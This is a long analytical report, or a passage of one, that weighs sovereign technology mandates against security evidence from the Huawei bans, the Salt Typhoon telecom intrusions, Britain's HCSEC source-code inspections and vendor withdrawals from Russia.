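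WPS Office, the main Chinese alternative to Microsoft Office, had a similar problem in 2024. ESET found that a spy group aligned with South Korea was using a zero-day in the Windows version. Its maker, Kingsoft, quietly released an incomplete fix in March 2024 and fixed the rest of the flaw around the end of May. WPS has hundreds of millions of users in many countries, so a captive market probably isn't the only reason for this carelessness.

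In December 2024, CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, accused American intelligence of two intrusions. It said the attackers exploited a flaw in a Chinese document-security system at a materials research institute, then sent malware through its software-update server to more than 270 machines. According to CNCERT, they also exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an American email server, to attack an energy-technology company. Outsiders have not confirmed the attribution. If CNCERT is right, the same adversary was able to exploit both domestic and foreign products, depending on what the target ran.

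### Comparison with SolarWinds and Exchange

Defenders of mandates can fairly reply that attackers hijack global products too. About 18,000 customers downloaded the tampered SolarWinds updates, and the attackers then went deeper into the networks of around 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. In early 2021, Chinese hackers used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange to break into tens of thousands of organisations.

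| Product | First known attack | Discovery or fix | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc | April 2017 | Late June 2017 | Mostly in Ukraine, plus foreign firms with offices there |
| ViPNet | May 2026 | Mid-July 2026 | At least eight Russian organisations |
| TrueConf Server | July 2026 | 18 June 2026, before the attacks | Russian organisations in several industries |
| SolarWinds | March 2020 | December 2020 | About 100 companies and nine US agencies |
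| Exchange | January 2021 | 2 March 2021 | Tens of thousands of organisations worldwide |

The domestic makers did not take longer to respond in these cases. The SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for nine months, far longer than the one in M.E.Doc. SolarWinds did not have a captive market, yet in 2019 an outside researcher found a password for one of its servers, "solarwinds123", on the public internet. However, these are famous cases, and attacks on products that few people examine are more likely to go undiscovered.

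The number of outside researchers differs more clearly. Separate companies in Taiwan, the United States and Denmark reported Exchange flaws to Microsoft. The detailed public analysis of HelloNet came from two Russian companies. One of them, Positive Technologies, is under American sanctions, which probably makes Western researchers less willing to exchange findings with it. Exports can bring in more researchers. Check Point, an Israeli company, found TrueConf's update weakness because a foreign government used the product. *About Remote Code Execution* (Leonov, 2026) notes that the 2026 server flaws also have numbers in the international CVE catalogue and are on the American government's list of flaws under active attack, but it lists the ViPNet flaw only under its number in the Russian national database. Defenders outside Russia are therefore less likely to hear of the ViPNet flaw, though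 few of them run ViPNet.

Fixes may also reach users of a global product faster. Microsoft said that customers had patched or protected 92% of Exchange servers within three weeks, under heavy pressure from governments and the press. No comparable figure exists for TrueConf or ViPNet.

The largest difference between hijacking a national product and hijacking a global one is where the victims are. Almost everyone who runs a national product is in the country the adversary is targeting, which makes the product more useful for espionage or sabotage against that state and leaves the state with most of the losses. An adversary that hijacks a global product has to pick its targets from users in many countries, and each extra victim is another chance of discovery. When attackers hijacked updates of Notepad++, a free text editor used around the world, in 2025, the known targets included a government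 body in the Philippines, a bank or similar institution in El Salvador and a technology company in Vietnam, according to Digital Terminal (2026).

Domestic products also tend to add to the foreign software on a computer more than they replace it. ViPNet's client runs on Windows, and NotPetya used a Windows flaw to spread from machines that M.E.Doc had infected. CNews' *Positive Technologies представила августовский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026) lists the four flaws that Positive Technologies considered most dangerous to companies in August 2026. One was in ViPNet and three were in Microsoft products, so a Russian ministry that uses ViPNet on Windows has to defend against all four.

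## Replacing foreign telecom equipment

Whoever controls a telecom network can read or cut off a whole country's traffic, so governments have spent heavily to keep out foreign equipment they distrust. The United States, Britain and several EU states are removing equipment made by named Chinese vendors. China wants its networks built with domestic equipment, and India wants the same for its state-owned operator BSNL, so only these two countries' policies are sovereign technology mandates.

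### Removing a named vendor

The case against Huawei and ZTE is based more on their access to networks than on any proven attack. A vendor updates its equipment for years and often maintains it remotely. China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese companies to support intelligence work, so Beijing could order a vendor to copy traffic or to disable a network in a crisis.

The American ban is based on a March 2020 law that requires the FCC, the telecom regulator, to list equipment that threatens national security and to help carriers pay to replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2025). Congress first provided $1.9 billion, while approved costs were $4.98 billion, so carriers initially got only about 39.5% of what they needed. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* reports that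 the FCC borrowed the rest in March 2025 and has since repaid the loan with proceeds from a spectrum auction.

Most of the carriers in the programme are small, and most had to finish the work by 8 May 2026. By mid-June, carriers had certified completion for 53 of 126 applications, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30% of the expected cost. About 35% of the carriers that sent updates had trouble getting replacement equipment, roughly twice the share six months earlier.

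The deadline for most of the remaining small carriers moved to 8 November 2026, and a few have longer. The FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks* (2026) gave NfinityLink until March 2027, after the carrier lost six weeks to a ransomware attack and data-centre construction made the equipment it needed scarce. Level 3, a subsidiary of the large carrier Lumen, has until May 2027 and has funding for less than 30% of its approved costs. It is also hard to check that the old equipment is gone. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports that a Utah provider paid $11,000 after admitting it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed its equipment.

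A ban can create a security problem if old equipment stays in use without fixes. The FCC has separately banned foreign-made consumer routers, and the makers of affected models were due to lose permission to update them in 2027. CE Pro's *FCC Extends Software Update Cutoff on Foreign-Made Routers Until 2029* (2026) reports that the regulator postponed the cutoff to 2029 mainly because unsupported hardware is dangerous. The router ban depends on where a device comes from, regardless of who sells it, so it is much closer to a sovereign technology mandate than the Huawei ban. Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components* reports that the FCC also wants its Covered List to include the parts inside a product, which would affect trusted makers that use Chinese parts.

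Britain, by contrast, banned Huawei's 5G equipment because of US sanctions on the company. British officials had inspected Huawei's code for years, and in January 2020 the government decided to allow the company a limited role in 5G. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to American chip technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then concluded that it could no longer vouch for future Huawei products because they would need substitute parts. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

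The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave UK ministers the legal power to restrict operators' use of Huawei equipment, and in October 2022 they sent directions to 35 operators. The government expected the policy to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. Operators had until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei equipment from the core, the central part of a network that routes traffic and identifies subscribers. BT narrowly missed that deadline. Operators may keep some Huawei equipment in fibre broadband networks.

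The EU has so far relied on voluntary guidance from 2020, and its members have applied it unevenly. Germany agreed with its operators in 2024 that they would remove Huawei and ZTE components from 5G cores by the end of 2026 and replace the Chinese software that manages the rest of their 5G networks by the end of 2029.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a binding rule on high-risk ICT suppliers. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) explains that the Commission would first designate a country as high-risk, and could then restrict any supplier established in that country or owned or controlled from there. Mobile operators would have three years from a supplier's designation to remove its components from key 5G assets such as the core.

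Telecom ministers called this the most controversial part of the proposal in June (Agence Europe, *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*). National governments asked for a more flexible deadline (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*), while the European Parliament moved to shorten it to two years (El Español, *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo*, 2026). Seventeen chief executives of telecom operators warned of costs of up to €40 billion (Euronews, *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown*, 2026). Their companies would pay, so they have a reason to estimate high.

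*EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in early December EU governments dropped the power to designate whole countries because they feared Chinese economic retaliation. They kept the power to ban individual suppliers. The Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a final text.

### Requiring home-built networks

China has not published a ban on foreign telecom vendors, but its national-security reviews have much the same effect. The 2017 Cybersecurity Law lets officials review purchases by critical-infrastructure operators. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that reviews of bids by Nokia and Ericsson could take three months or more, and that their combined share of China's mobile-network market had fallen from 12% in 2020 to about 4% in 2024. According to the Wall Street Journal, officials also told the largest carriers in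 early 2024 to replace the foreign processors in their networks by 2027. China has not published an overall cost.

India has two policies on telecom equipment. Since June 2021, operators have been allowed to connect new equipment only from sources the government has approved as trusted. Private operators can meet this rule with equipment from Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung. BSNL faces a stricter rule. In 2020, after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought at the border, it cancelled a tender for 4G equipment, and the government decided that its network should use an Indian-designed system. The government could do this because it owns BSNL, and a 2017 order already gave Indian-made goods preference in public purchases.

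The software company Tata Consultancy Services put BSNL's 4G system together, using a core from C-DOT, a state research centre, and radio equipment from Tejas Networks, part of the Tata group. Prime Minister Modi launched the network nationally in September 2025, when the government put the cost at about ₹37,000 crore (a little over $4 billion). BSNL has about 100,000 4G towers and plans 50,000 to 60,000 more, according to Free Press Journal's *BSNL Plans Up To 60,000 More 4G Towers*. New orders continue, including one from July 2026 worth ₹856 crore for 7,613 sites in western India (*ITI Wins Rs 856 Crore BSNL 4G Network Expansion Order* (2026)).

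BSNL's 4G network arrived about nine years after India's private operators had 4G across most of the country. The mandate can explain at most five years of that delay, because BSNL was already far behind in 2020.

### How Salt Typhoon got in

*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the Chinese group Salt Typhoon breached at least nine large American telecom and broadband providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of Donald Trump and other leading politicians. China denies involvement.

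In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries published a joint advisory on the campaign, which they dated back to at least 2021. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said the attackers were exploiting large, often hard-to-monitor routers that carry traffic across and between telecom networks. The advisory named three Chinese companies that it said supplied China's military and intelligence services. It also said the attackers were succeeding with publicly known flaws and that investigators had not seen them use any zero-days. IMDA's *Salt Typhoon operation*, a summary by Singapore's telecom regulator, lists five flaws, all in American companies' products.

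| Product | What the flaw allowed | First fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Smart Install | Running code on a network switch | March 2018 |
| Cisco IOS XE (two flaws) | Creating an administrator account without a password, then taking full control | October 2023 |
| Ivanti Connect Secure | Running commands on a VPN server | January 2024 |
| Palo Alto PAN-OS | Running commands on a firewall without logging in | April 2024 |

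The Cisco Smart Install flaw was therefore more than seven years old when the advisory came out. After entering a router, the attackers mostly used its ordinary functions:

1. They changed the router's access rules and opened unusual ports so that they could return.
2. They used its built-in traffic capture to copy what passed through it.
3. They redirected requests from the login system to machines they controlled, which gave them administrators' passwords.
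4. They used what they had learned to reach more devices, and sent data out through tunnels or through the links between providers.
5. They deleted logs.

Stolen passwords may have mattered more than flaws in the equipment. Talos, Cisco's research group, reported in February 2025 that the attackers had used valid logins in nearly every intrusion it had investigated, and it confirmed the use of a Cisco flaw in only one. Cisco has an interest in blaming passwords, but both explanations could be true, because attackers can use a flaw in one router to get the passwords for many others. A White House official said in December 2024 that a single administrator account at one carrier had access to more than 100,000 routers.

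FBI officials said in August 2025 that the hacking campaign had reached 80 countries and more than 600 organisations, at least 200 of them American. The 600 figure reportedly counts organisations the FBI had notified of the hackers' interest, so some may not have been breached.

T-Mobile says the Salt Typhoon attackers reached it through another provider's connection by impersonating a trusted router at the edge of its network, and that it stopped them before they got to customers' calls or texts. TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) notes that the company's account lacks the technical detail needed to verify this. According to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026), the company's security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Washington state and cut the compromised system's cable.

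Gallagher also reports that a June 2022 study for CISA described "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telecom networks, and that the agency kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden said that publishing it would have given Congress time to prevent the attacks by requiring security standards. It is uncertain whether publication would have prevented them. One weakness in the study was SS7, an old system that phone companies worldwide use to route calls and texts to one another. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for early reconnaissance but did not get in through it. Replacing one vendor's equipment would not remove that weakness, because all the vendors support the same standard.

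### Wiretapping systems

Many governments require telecom companies to build in a way for police and intelligence agencies to tap calls, known as lawful intercept. The United States does so under a 1994 law called CALEA. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA said that hackers linked to China had stolen call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance. A list of wiretap targets could show China which of its agents the United States had identified. Officials have not published how the hackers reached this information or who made the systems that held it.

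An earlier case shows how someone can turn the wiretapping function itself against a government. In 2004 Vodafone Greece ran its network on switches from Ericsson. The part of Ericsson's software that copies calls had arrived with an upgrade, but Vodafone had not bought the companion program that lets staff order and record wiretaps. Around the time of the Athens Olympics that August, intruders secretly installed software that worked as follows:

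1. It gave the copying function a hidden list of phone numbers.
2. When one of those phones made or received a call, the switch sent a copy of the conversation to one of 14 prepaid mobile phones.
3. The software hid itself from the switch's list of running programs and could turn off the log of operators' commands.

Computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the attack on Vodafone's Greek network in a 2007 article. The intruders listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis. Vodafone noticed a problem only because the intruders' update to their rogue software in January 2005 stopped some text messages from being delivered. The company asked Ericsson for help, and Ericsson found the software. Vodafone then removed it before the police could trace the phones the intruders were using to listen. In 2015 Greece issued an arrest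 warrant for a former official at the American embassy in Athens, but no trial has settled who was responsible.

There is no sign that Ericsson took part in the intrusion. The intruders needed detailed knowledge of its software and probably help from an insider. A Greek-made switch with the same wiretapping function would have carried the same risk, and a government that orders a home-built network will normally want that function too.

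A Dutch case supports removing vendors. In 2021 the newspaper de Volkskrant published the findings of a confidential 2010 study of KPN, the largest Dutch telecom company. The study found that Huawei staff could have listened to the calls of any KPN mobile customer, including the prime minister, and could see which numbers Dutch police and intelligence services were tapping. KPN said it had never found evidence that Huawei had misused this access, though misuse might not have left any.

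### Salt Typhoon as a test of the bans

The ban on Huawei and ZTE was meant to stop a vendor's government from spying on or sabotaging a network through the vendor. Salt Typhoon broke into American networks through American routers four years after the law, and nothing public suggests that it used a vendor in this way. The breach therefore does not show that the ban failed, though critics can easily present it as a failure.

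The ban could also have made little difference at most of the named victims. The largest American carriers had bought hardly any Huawei equipment because officials had discouraged such purchases for years, and most of the replacement money went to small rural carriers. Lumen is a partial exception because its subsidiary Level 3 is still replacing listed equipment, but nobody has publicly linked that equipment to the breach.

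Salt Typhoon might even be evidence that the ban works, because a state that could ask a vendor for access would have less need to break into routers. The group's activity elsewhere makes this less convincing. Recorded Future, an American security company, found in early 2025 that the group had also compromised Cisco devices at telecom companies in Italy, South Africa and Thailand, where Huawei is a major supplier. China may be unable to use Huawei for espionage in those countries, or unwilling to risk the company's exports. The compromised companies may also have had little Huawei equipment themselves.

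The case for the bans is stronger on sabotage, but China has other ways to carry it out. In 2023 Microsoft and American agencies exposed Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had entered American power, water and communications systems, apparently to prepare to disrupt them in a conflict. The group got in through flaws in security appliances and hid its traffic by sending it through hacked home and small-office routers, many of them old Cisco and Netgear models.

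The bans on Chinese carriers were also incomplete. *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a bipartisan House report of August 2026, which found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and network links in the United States after regulators acted against them. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of their networks appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used. This is weak evidence that the carrier helped, since traffic can cross a network without its owner's involvement.

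Salt Typhoon shows that buying from trusted countries left the most common route of attack open. Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks would pass any American test of nationality, but the attackers still got in through their products, largely because operators had not installed fixes or had given single accounts too much access. The US government has spent billions on replacing foreign vendors' equipment but has imposed few rules on how carriers run the equipment they have. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling that November under a new chairman.

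T-Mobile's experience also suggests that the operator matters more to security than the vendor's nationality. T-Mobile was under the same ban as AT&T and Verizon and apparently lost much less. It may also have been luckier, since the attackers reached it through another provider and may have had less time in its network.

### How home-built networks have fared

A fair comparison would need similar operators, some with domestic equipment and some without, that the same adversaries wanted to break into. Investigators would have to search all of them equally hard for intruders and record how each intruder got in, to distinguish a vendor's misconduct from an old flaw or a stolen password.

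India comes closest to these conditions. BSNL runs the Indian system, while its private rivals, Airtel and Jio, rely heavily on foreign equipment, and all three presumably interest the same intelligence services. Since 2022 Indian organisations have had to report serious incidents to the national response team, CERT-In, within six hours, so the government already holds some of the figures, but it does not publish them by operator.

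The one known BSNL breach from this period is weak evidence about the security of the Indian equipment. In May 2024 a seller offered a large set of BSNL data online, supposedly including SIM card details. The government later told Parliament that one BSNL file server had held similar data, and that the equipment maker had reported no breach of the database that identifies subscribers to the network. BSNL had put only a small part of the Indian system into service by then.

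The other evidence is about service. A BSNL official said in October 2026 that the home-built 4G network was delivering the expected results (Ghosh, 2026, *BSNL Plans To Expand Made in India 5G Network Across India*). No independent security assessment of the network appears to be public.

China's networks have been mostly Chinese-made for years, and what is known about attacks on them comes from leaks and Chinese accusations. In 2013 Snowden told the South China Morning Post that the NSA was hacking Chinese mobile companies to collect text messages. In 2022 China's national virus-response centre and the security company Qihoo 360 said that the NSA had stolen passwords for Chinese telecom operators' firewalls, some made by Cisco and some by the Chinese company Topsec, and used them to get in and look up the records of people in sensitive positions. Outsiders have not confirmed the 2022 claims,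 and Beijing has an interest in accusing the United States. If they are true, American spies got into Chinese networks in much the same way as Salt Typhoon got into American ones, and a Chinese-made firewall did not stop them.

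## Audit access: what inspecting source code revealed about Huawei

Britain inspected a foreign vendor's products closely, although supporters of sovereign technology mandates argue that a government can inspect local products more easily than foreign ones. From 2010, a centre in Banbury studied the source code of Huawei equipment in British telecom networks, and from 2015 an official board published yearly reports on its work.

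### Who ran the centre

Huawei owned and paid for the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), but the British government controlled most of what it did. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products mattered to national security. GCHQ also led the appointment of senior managers. Oliver Dowden, then digital secretary, said in 2020 that the centre was legally part of Huawei to protect the company's intellectual property, according to Verdict.

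The centre had only 39 staff at the end of 2020, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). All permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, which usually took about six months to obtain. Three recruits failed the checks in 2017 and had to leave.

The head of the NCSC chaired the Oversight Board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecom industry. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence each year and found only minor problems. In 2019, Huawei received three reports on low-impact issues before the NCSC or the operators did. But the board complained that a contractual matter in 2020 had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. The published findings are probably better evidence of independence than the audits, because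 they were very damaging to Huawei and the board approved them unanimously.

### What the inspectors found

| Year examined | Products evaluated | Flaws and other issues reported | Builds matched to source code | Board's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | "Significant number" | 1 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Several hundred | 1, which no operator could install | Limited assurance |
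| 2019 | 42 | Well above 2018 | 8 | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24 | No figure given | 8 | "No overall improvement" in quality |

The board gave "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks of using Huawei equipment. The NCSC attributed the rise in reported flaws in 2019 to better inspection and a few badly written components, so the rise is not a sign that Huawei's products were getting worse.

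Many of the flaws were basic, such as default passwords and weak encryption. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) gives several examples from the software of a 4G base station:

- One version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six complete copies, but it still contained code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.
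- On a circuit board that handled traffic from outside, about 1,200 of roughly 9,600 calls to common memory functions used unsafe variants, which make it easier for an attacker to overwrite the program's memory. Huawei's own rules prohibited them.
- In places, programmers had redefined a "safe" function so that it ran the unsafe version. Anyone who read only the function's name would have thought the code was safe.

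Many products also used an old operating system in which every program shared the same memory, so a flaw in one program could expose all the others. The system's maker was due to end normal support in 2020, well before Huawei planned to retire the products. At the end of 2020, Huawei and the operators still had to fix about a quarter of the affected circuit boards.

The most serious case came in 2019, when inspectors found critical flaws in fixed-broadband equipment that were exposed to users. Operators had to take "extraordinary action" to protect their networks. Huawei patched the flaws on time, but its patch added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. The board also wrote that inspectors delayed giving Huawei full details of a flaw of "national significance" that year so that Britain could assess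 and reduce the danger first. BloombergQuint's *U.K. Found 'Critical' Weakness in Huawei Equipment* treats the two as the same incident, which is plausible, but the board did not explicitly link them. The NCSC knew of no attacks in Britain that used the flaws.

The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. PortSwigger's *Security concerns but no evidence of spying tied to Chinese vendor* reports a similar statement by the agency's head, Ciaran Martin. Hundreds of ordinary mistakes suggest carelessness, since a spy agency would have little reason to scatter them through a product. However, one deliberate flaw would be very hard to distinguish from so many accidental ones. China could also look for the accidental flaws, as the British inspectors did, and would not need to plant its own.

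### Why reading the code was not enough

Programmers write human-readable source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine code that the equipment runs. A hostile supplier could show inspectors clean source code and ship a binary with a backdoor. A badly organised supplier might accidentally build the binary from a different version of the code than the one inspected.

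The centre's answer was to test for "binary equivalence", which Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, explained to the New Statesman (2019). It involves roughly these steps:

1. Huawei supplies the source code, along with the tools and settings it used to build the product.
2. Inspectors study the source code.
3. Inspectors build their own binary from that code.
4. They compare it with Huawei's released binary and account for any differences. Some are harmless, such as the date of the build.
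5. They check that operators are running the same released version.

A first attempt in 2011 failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and finished delivering it in 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*. The inspectors had therefore spent most of the centre's first seven years looking at incomplete code.

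Huawei's own engineers could not reliably build the same binary twice from the full source code. Some of their tools were so old that they were no longer supported, and some produced different results from the same input. The build computers still held files from earlier products. In 2018, the inspectors could not be confident that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

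By the end of 2019, inspectors had matched only eight builds to their source code, though they evaluated 42 products that year. Huawei had supported this work as a special project for Britain and had not made it part of its normal process. The four British operators were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and inspectors had to study each one separately. Huawei said these came from a global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this, so it could not rely on findings from researchers in other countries.

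A successful match also has limits:

- The board noted that it says nothing about whether the code is secure.
- The compiler could itself add a backdoor. The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that this can be done without leaving any trace in the source code of the program or the compiler. If Huawei supplied a compromised compiler, the inspectors' binary would contain the same backdoor and the comparison would succeed.
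- Source code does not reveal what is in the chips.
- Updates can change a product after the inspection. The centre aimed to evaluate each relevant product at least every two years, while Huawei released large patches in between.

In January 2020, the NCSC said the arrangements ensured that hidden malicious functions "could be detected" if they existed, according to Express & Star's *Huawei risk can be mitigated, cyber security experts say* (2020). That was optimistic given how few builds the centre had matched. Inspectors can also overlook a serious weakness even when they examine the right product, as the certification laboratory did when it missed the dead loop in Juniper's firewalls. The NCSC argued more convincingly that China had easier and more effective ways to attack Britain than a backdoor in Huawei equipment.

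### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

The NCSC (2020) advised operators to keep any "high-risk vendor" out of the sensitive core of their 5G and fibre networks and to limit it to 35% of the rest. Its criteria included the quality of a vendor's engineering and whether the vendor's home state has hacking abilities that it might use against British interests. They also included how much influence that state has over the vendor and whether its laws could force the vendor to break British law, which inspecting source code cannot reveal.

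The UK Government's *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003*, issued in October 2022, gives the legal reasons for restricting Huawei:

- China attacks British interests online and can order Chinese companies to help. It can also give orders to Huawei's employees without the company's knowledge.
- Huawei's products were poorly engineered.
- American sanctions had forced Huawei to use unknown and untested tools and parts.
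- Huawei had an estimated 44% of Britain's fibre access network and 35% of its mobile access network in July 2019, so Britain risked becoming dependent on it.

The evidence on engineering came directly from the centre, but the sanctions made its work much harder. The NCSC said the American rules of May 2020 appeared to stop Huawei from sending affected equipment and designs to its own subsidiary, which included the centre. Huawei and the NCSC solved this in November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company, which Huawei still owned indirectly. The move did not settle the NCSC's doubts about equipment made with the untested tools and parts.

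Audit access can depend on a third country, and it also depends on how much the vendor wants to sell. Huawei wanted the British market enough to open its code to people with ties to a foreign intelligence agency. A smaller country might not have got the same terms.

The Swiss parliamentary committee that investigated Crypto AG thought that a state could inspect encryption devices and influence their design only if a manufacturer made them at home. Contrary to the committee's view, Britain was able to inspect Huawei's source code, but it had only limited influence over the company's engineering. British officials first demanded proper control of Huawei's build process in 2010, and it was still inconsistent in 2018. After the broadband flaws, the NCSC required Huawei to rewrite the affected code completely, but Huawei rewrote only some of it. By the end of 2020, however, Huawei had effectively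 fixed every flaw that the centre had reported that year.

### Source-code demands by Russia, China and India

Other governments have asked foreign companies for source code, usually as a condition of selling to state bodies or regulated industries. Some companies had already offered limited access. In 2003, Microsoft began letting selected governments, including Russia and China, read Windows source code under supervision.

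| Country | What it asked for | How companies responded |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Code reviews by approved laboratories before it certified security products | Cisco, IBM and SAP agreed; Symantec stopped allowing reviews in 2016 |
| China | Under 2014 rules for banks' suppliers, source code and audits | Foreign business groups protested, and China suspended the rules in 2015 |
| India | Under 2010 telecom rules, source code held by a third party for inspection | Western vendors objected, and India changed the rules in 2011 |

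Outside these rules, IBM let Chinese officials view some of its code in a controlled room in 2015, while Apple told the US Congress in 2016 that it had refused a Chinese request for its code. India has returned to the idea, and since April 2025 it has required makers of internet-connected security cameras to submit their source code to Indian laboratories for testing. Reuters reported in January 2026 that India was considering a similar rule for smartphones and that Apple and Samsung opposed it. The government denied that it planned to demand source code.

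The main objection to these reviews is that they can help the inspecting state attack. A reviewer who finds a flaw can report it to the maker or quietly pass it to an intelligence service, and customers in other countries usually run the same code. Reuters reported in 2017 that a Russian laboratory, Echelon, had reviewed ArcSight, an American product that the Pentagon used to detect intrusions. Echelon's president said the company had to tell the Russian government about any flaws it found, but did so only after informing the maker and getting its permission. Reuters knew of no attack resulting from such a review. That is only mildly reassuring, because victims could rarely tell how an attacker had learned of a flaw. In 2018, Congress required the Pentagon's software suppliers to disclose foreign reviews of their code.

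A state can also learn of security flaws without seeing any source code. Since September 2021, China has required companies that sell network products there to report flaws to the government within 48 hours of discovering them. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that this rule had probably contributed to Chinese groups' greater use of zero-days.

The same objection applies to Britain. GCHQ hacks foreign targets as well as protecting British networks, and for a time in 2019 its staff knew details of a serious flaw that Huawei did not. The stated reason was defensive, and no public evidence suggests that GCHQ exploited the flaw. Since 2012 the centre had usually reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. This is a good safeguard because the vendor can start work on a fix as soon as the state learns of the problem, but compliance is harder to check when the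 inspector is secretive.

### Whether domestic products get the same scrutiny

Huawei complained that Britain inspected its products more closely than other vendors' and had no evidence that they were worse. The UK Government replied in *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022) that Huawei posed significantly greater combined risks than other vendors, but the document did not compare code quality. Huawei had earlier called for all vendors to face an equally strict test, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it was right that several hundred flaws mean little without a comparison.

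In 2019, the American company Finite State scanned the software of a Huawei network switch and similar models from the American makers Juniper and Arista, and rated Huawei's worst in most categories. This automated scan of finished software could have counted flaws that no attacker could reach, and it covered only one model from each company.

A mandate makes inspection legally easier, but it does not make the government inspect or publish what it finds. Russia requires certification for ViPNet and similar products, yet attackers still found a serious flaw in ViPNet's updater. University researchers did the most thorough public examination of South Korea's banking programs, and they had to work without the source code. A government may also be reluctant to publish several hundred faults in a product it has required everyone to use, while Britain had little to lose politically by criticising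 Huawei.

There is no well-known equivalent of the Huawei reports for a domestic telecom vendor. The closest examples of open scrutiny come from electronic voting. In 2019, Moscow published parts of its online voting system and invited people to attack it. The French researcher Pierrick Gaudry found that the system's encryption keys were so short that an ordinary computer could break them in about 20 minutes. The city replaced the scheme before the election.

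Switzerland has gone further. In 2019, Swiss Post released the source code of a voting system written by the Spanish company Scytl, and outside researchers found that someone running the system could have altered votes and produced a false proof that nothing had changed. Swiss Post withdrew the system, bought the rights to the code and continued developing it in Switzerland. Since 2021, the Swiss government has paid independent experts to examine the new version and published their reports, including the faults they found.

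## Supply cutoffs by foreign governments and vendors

Inspecting a product doesn't prevent the supplier or its government from withdrawing it. Supply cutoffs have become the strongest recent argument for sovereign technology mandates because since 2022 they have affected Russian companies, an Indian oil refiner and, in June 2026, users of two American AI models worldwide.

### Vendor withdrawals in Russia and India

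Within two weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Oracle, SAP, Cisco, Microsoft, Adobe and IBM had stopped new sales in Russia or suspended their business there. Fortinet, an American firewall maker, also ended technical support. In December 2023, EU sanctions banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to Russian companies, and from September 2024 US sanctions banned cloud services and IT support for the same kinds of software.

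What a customer lost depended on how it received the product.

| Product | When the supplier leaves | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Stops working | Customer may lose data it has not copied |
| Firewall or antivirus with a subscription | Keeps running | Detection rules go out of date |
| Software on the customer's own machines | Keeps running | Misses security fixes |
| Hardware | Keeps running | Fails without spare parts |

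Windows computers in Russia largely kept receiving security updates, but in March 2024 Russian businesses learned that they would lose access to dozens of Microsoft's cloud products.

Russian organisations also had reason to distrust the updates they could still get. In March 2022 the maintainer of node-ipc, a free component that many programs include, added code that overwrote files on computers with Russian or Belarusian internet addresses. Sberbank then advised people to temporarily stop updating their software. In October 2022 FSTEC, the Russian agency that certifies security products, published a procedure for testing foreign updates before installing them. Such tests can catch sabotage, but they also delay fixes for known flaws.

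Nobody has measured how much all this harmed Russian security. Attacks on Russia rose sharply after the invasion, so a rise in breaches would not prove that missing updates caused them. Many firms also kept their Western software, as Sherman reported, and some got fixes through resellers or foreign subsidiaries. The July 2025 breach of the airline Aeroflot shows why the cause is hard to establish. Two pro-Ukrainian groups broke in, Aeroflot cancelled dozens of flights, and one group said the company still used Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. Microsoft had ended normal support for both by 2015, so if the claim is true, the airline had neglected its systems long before any vendor left.

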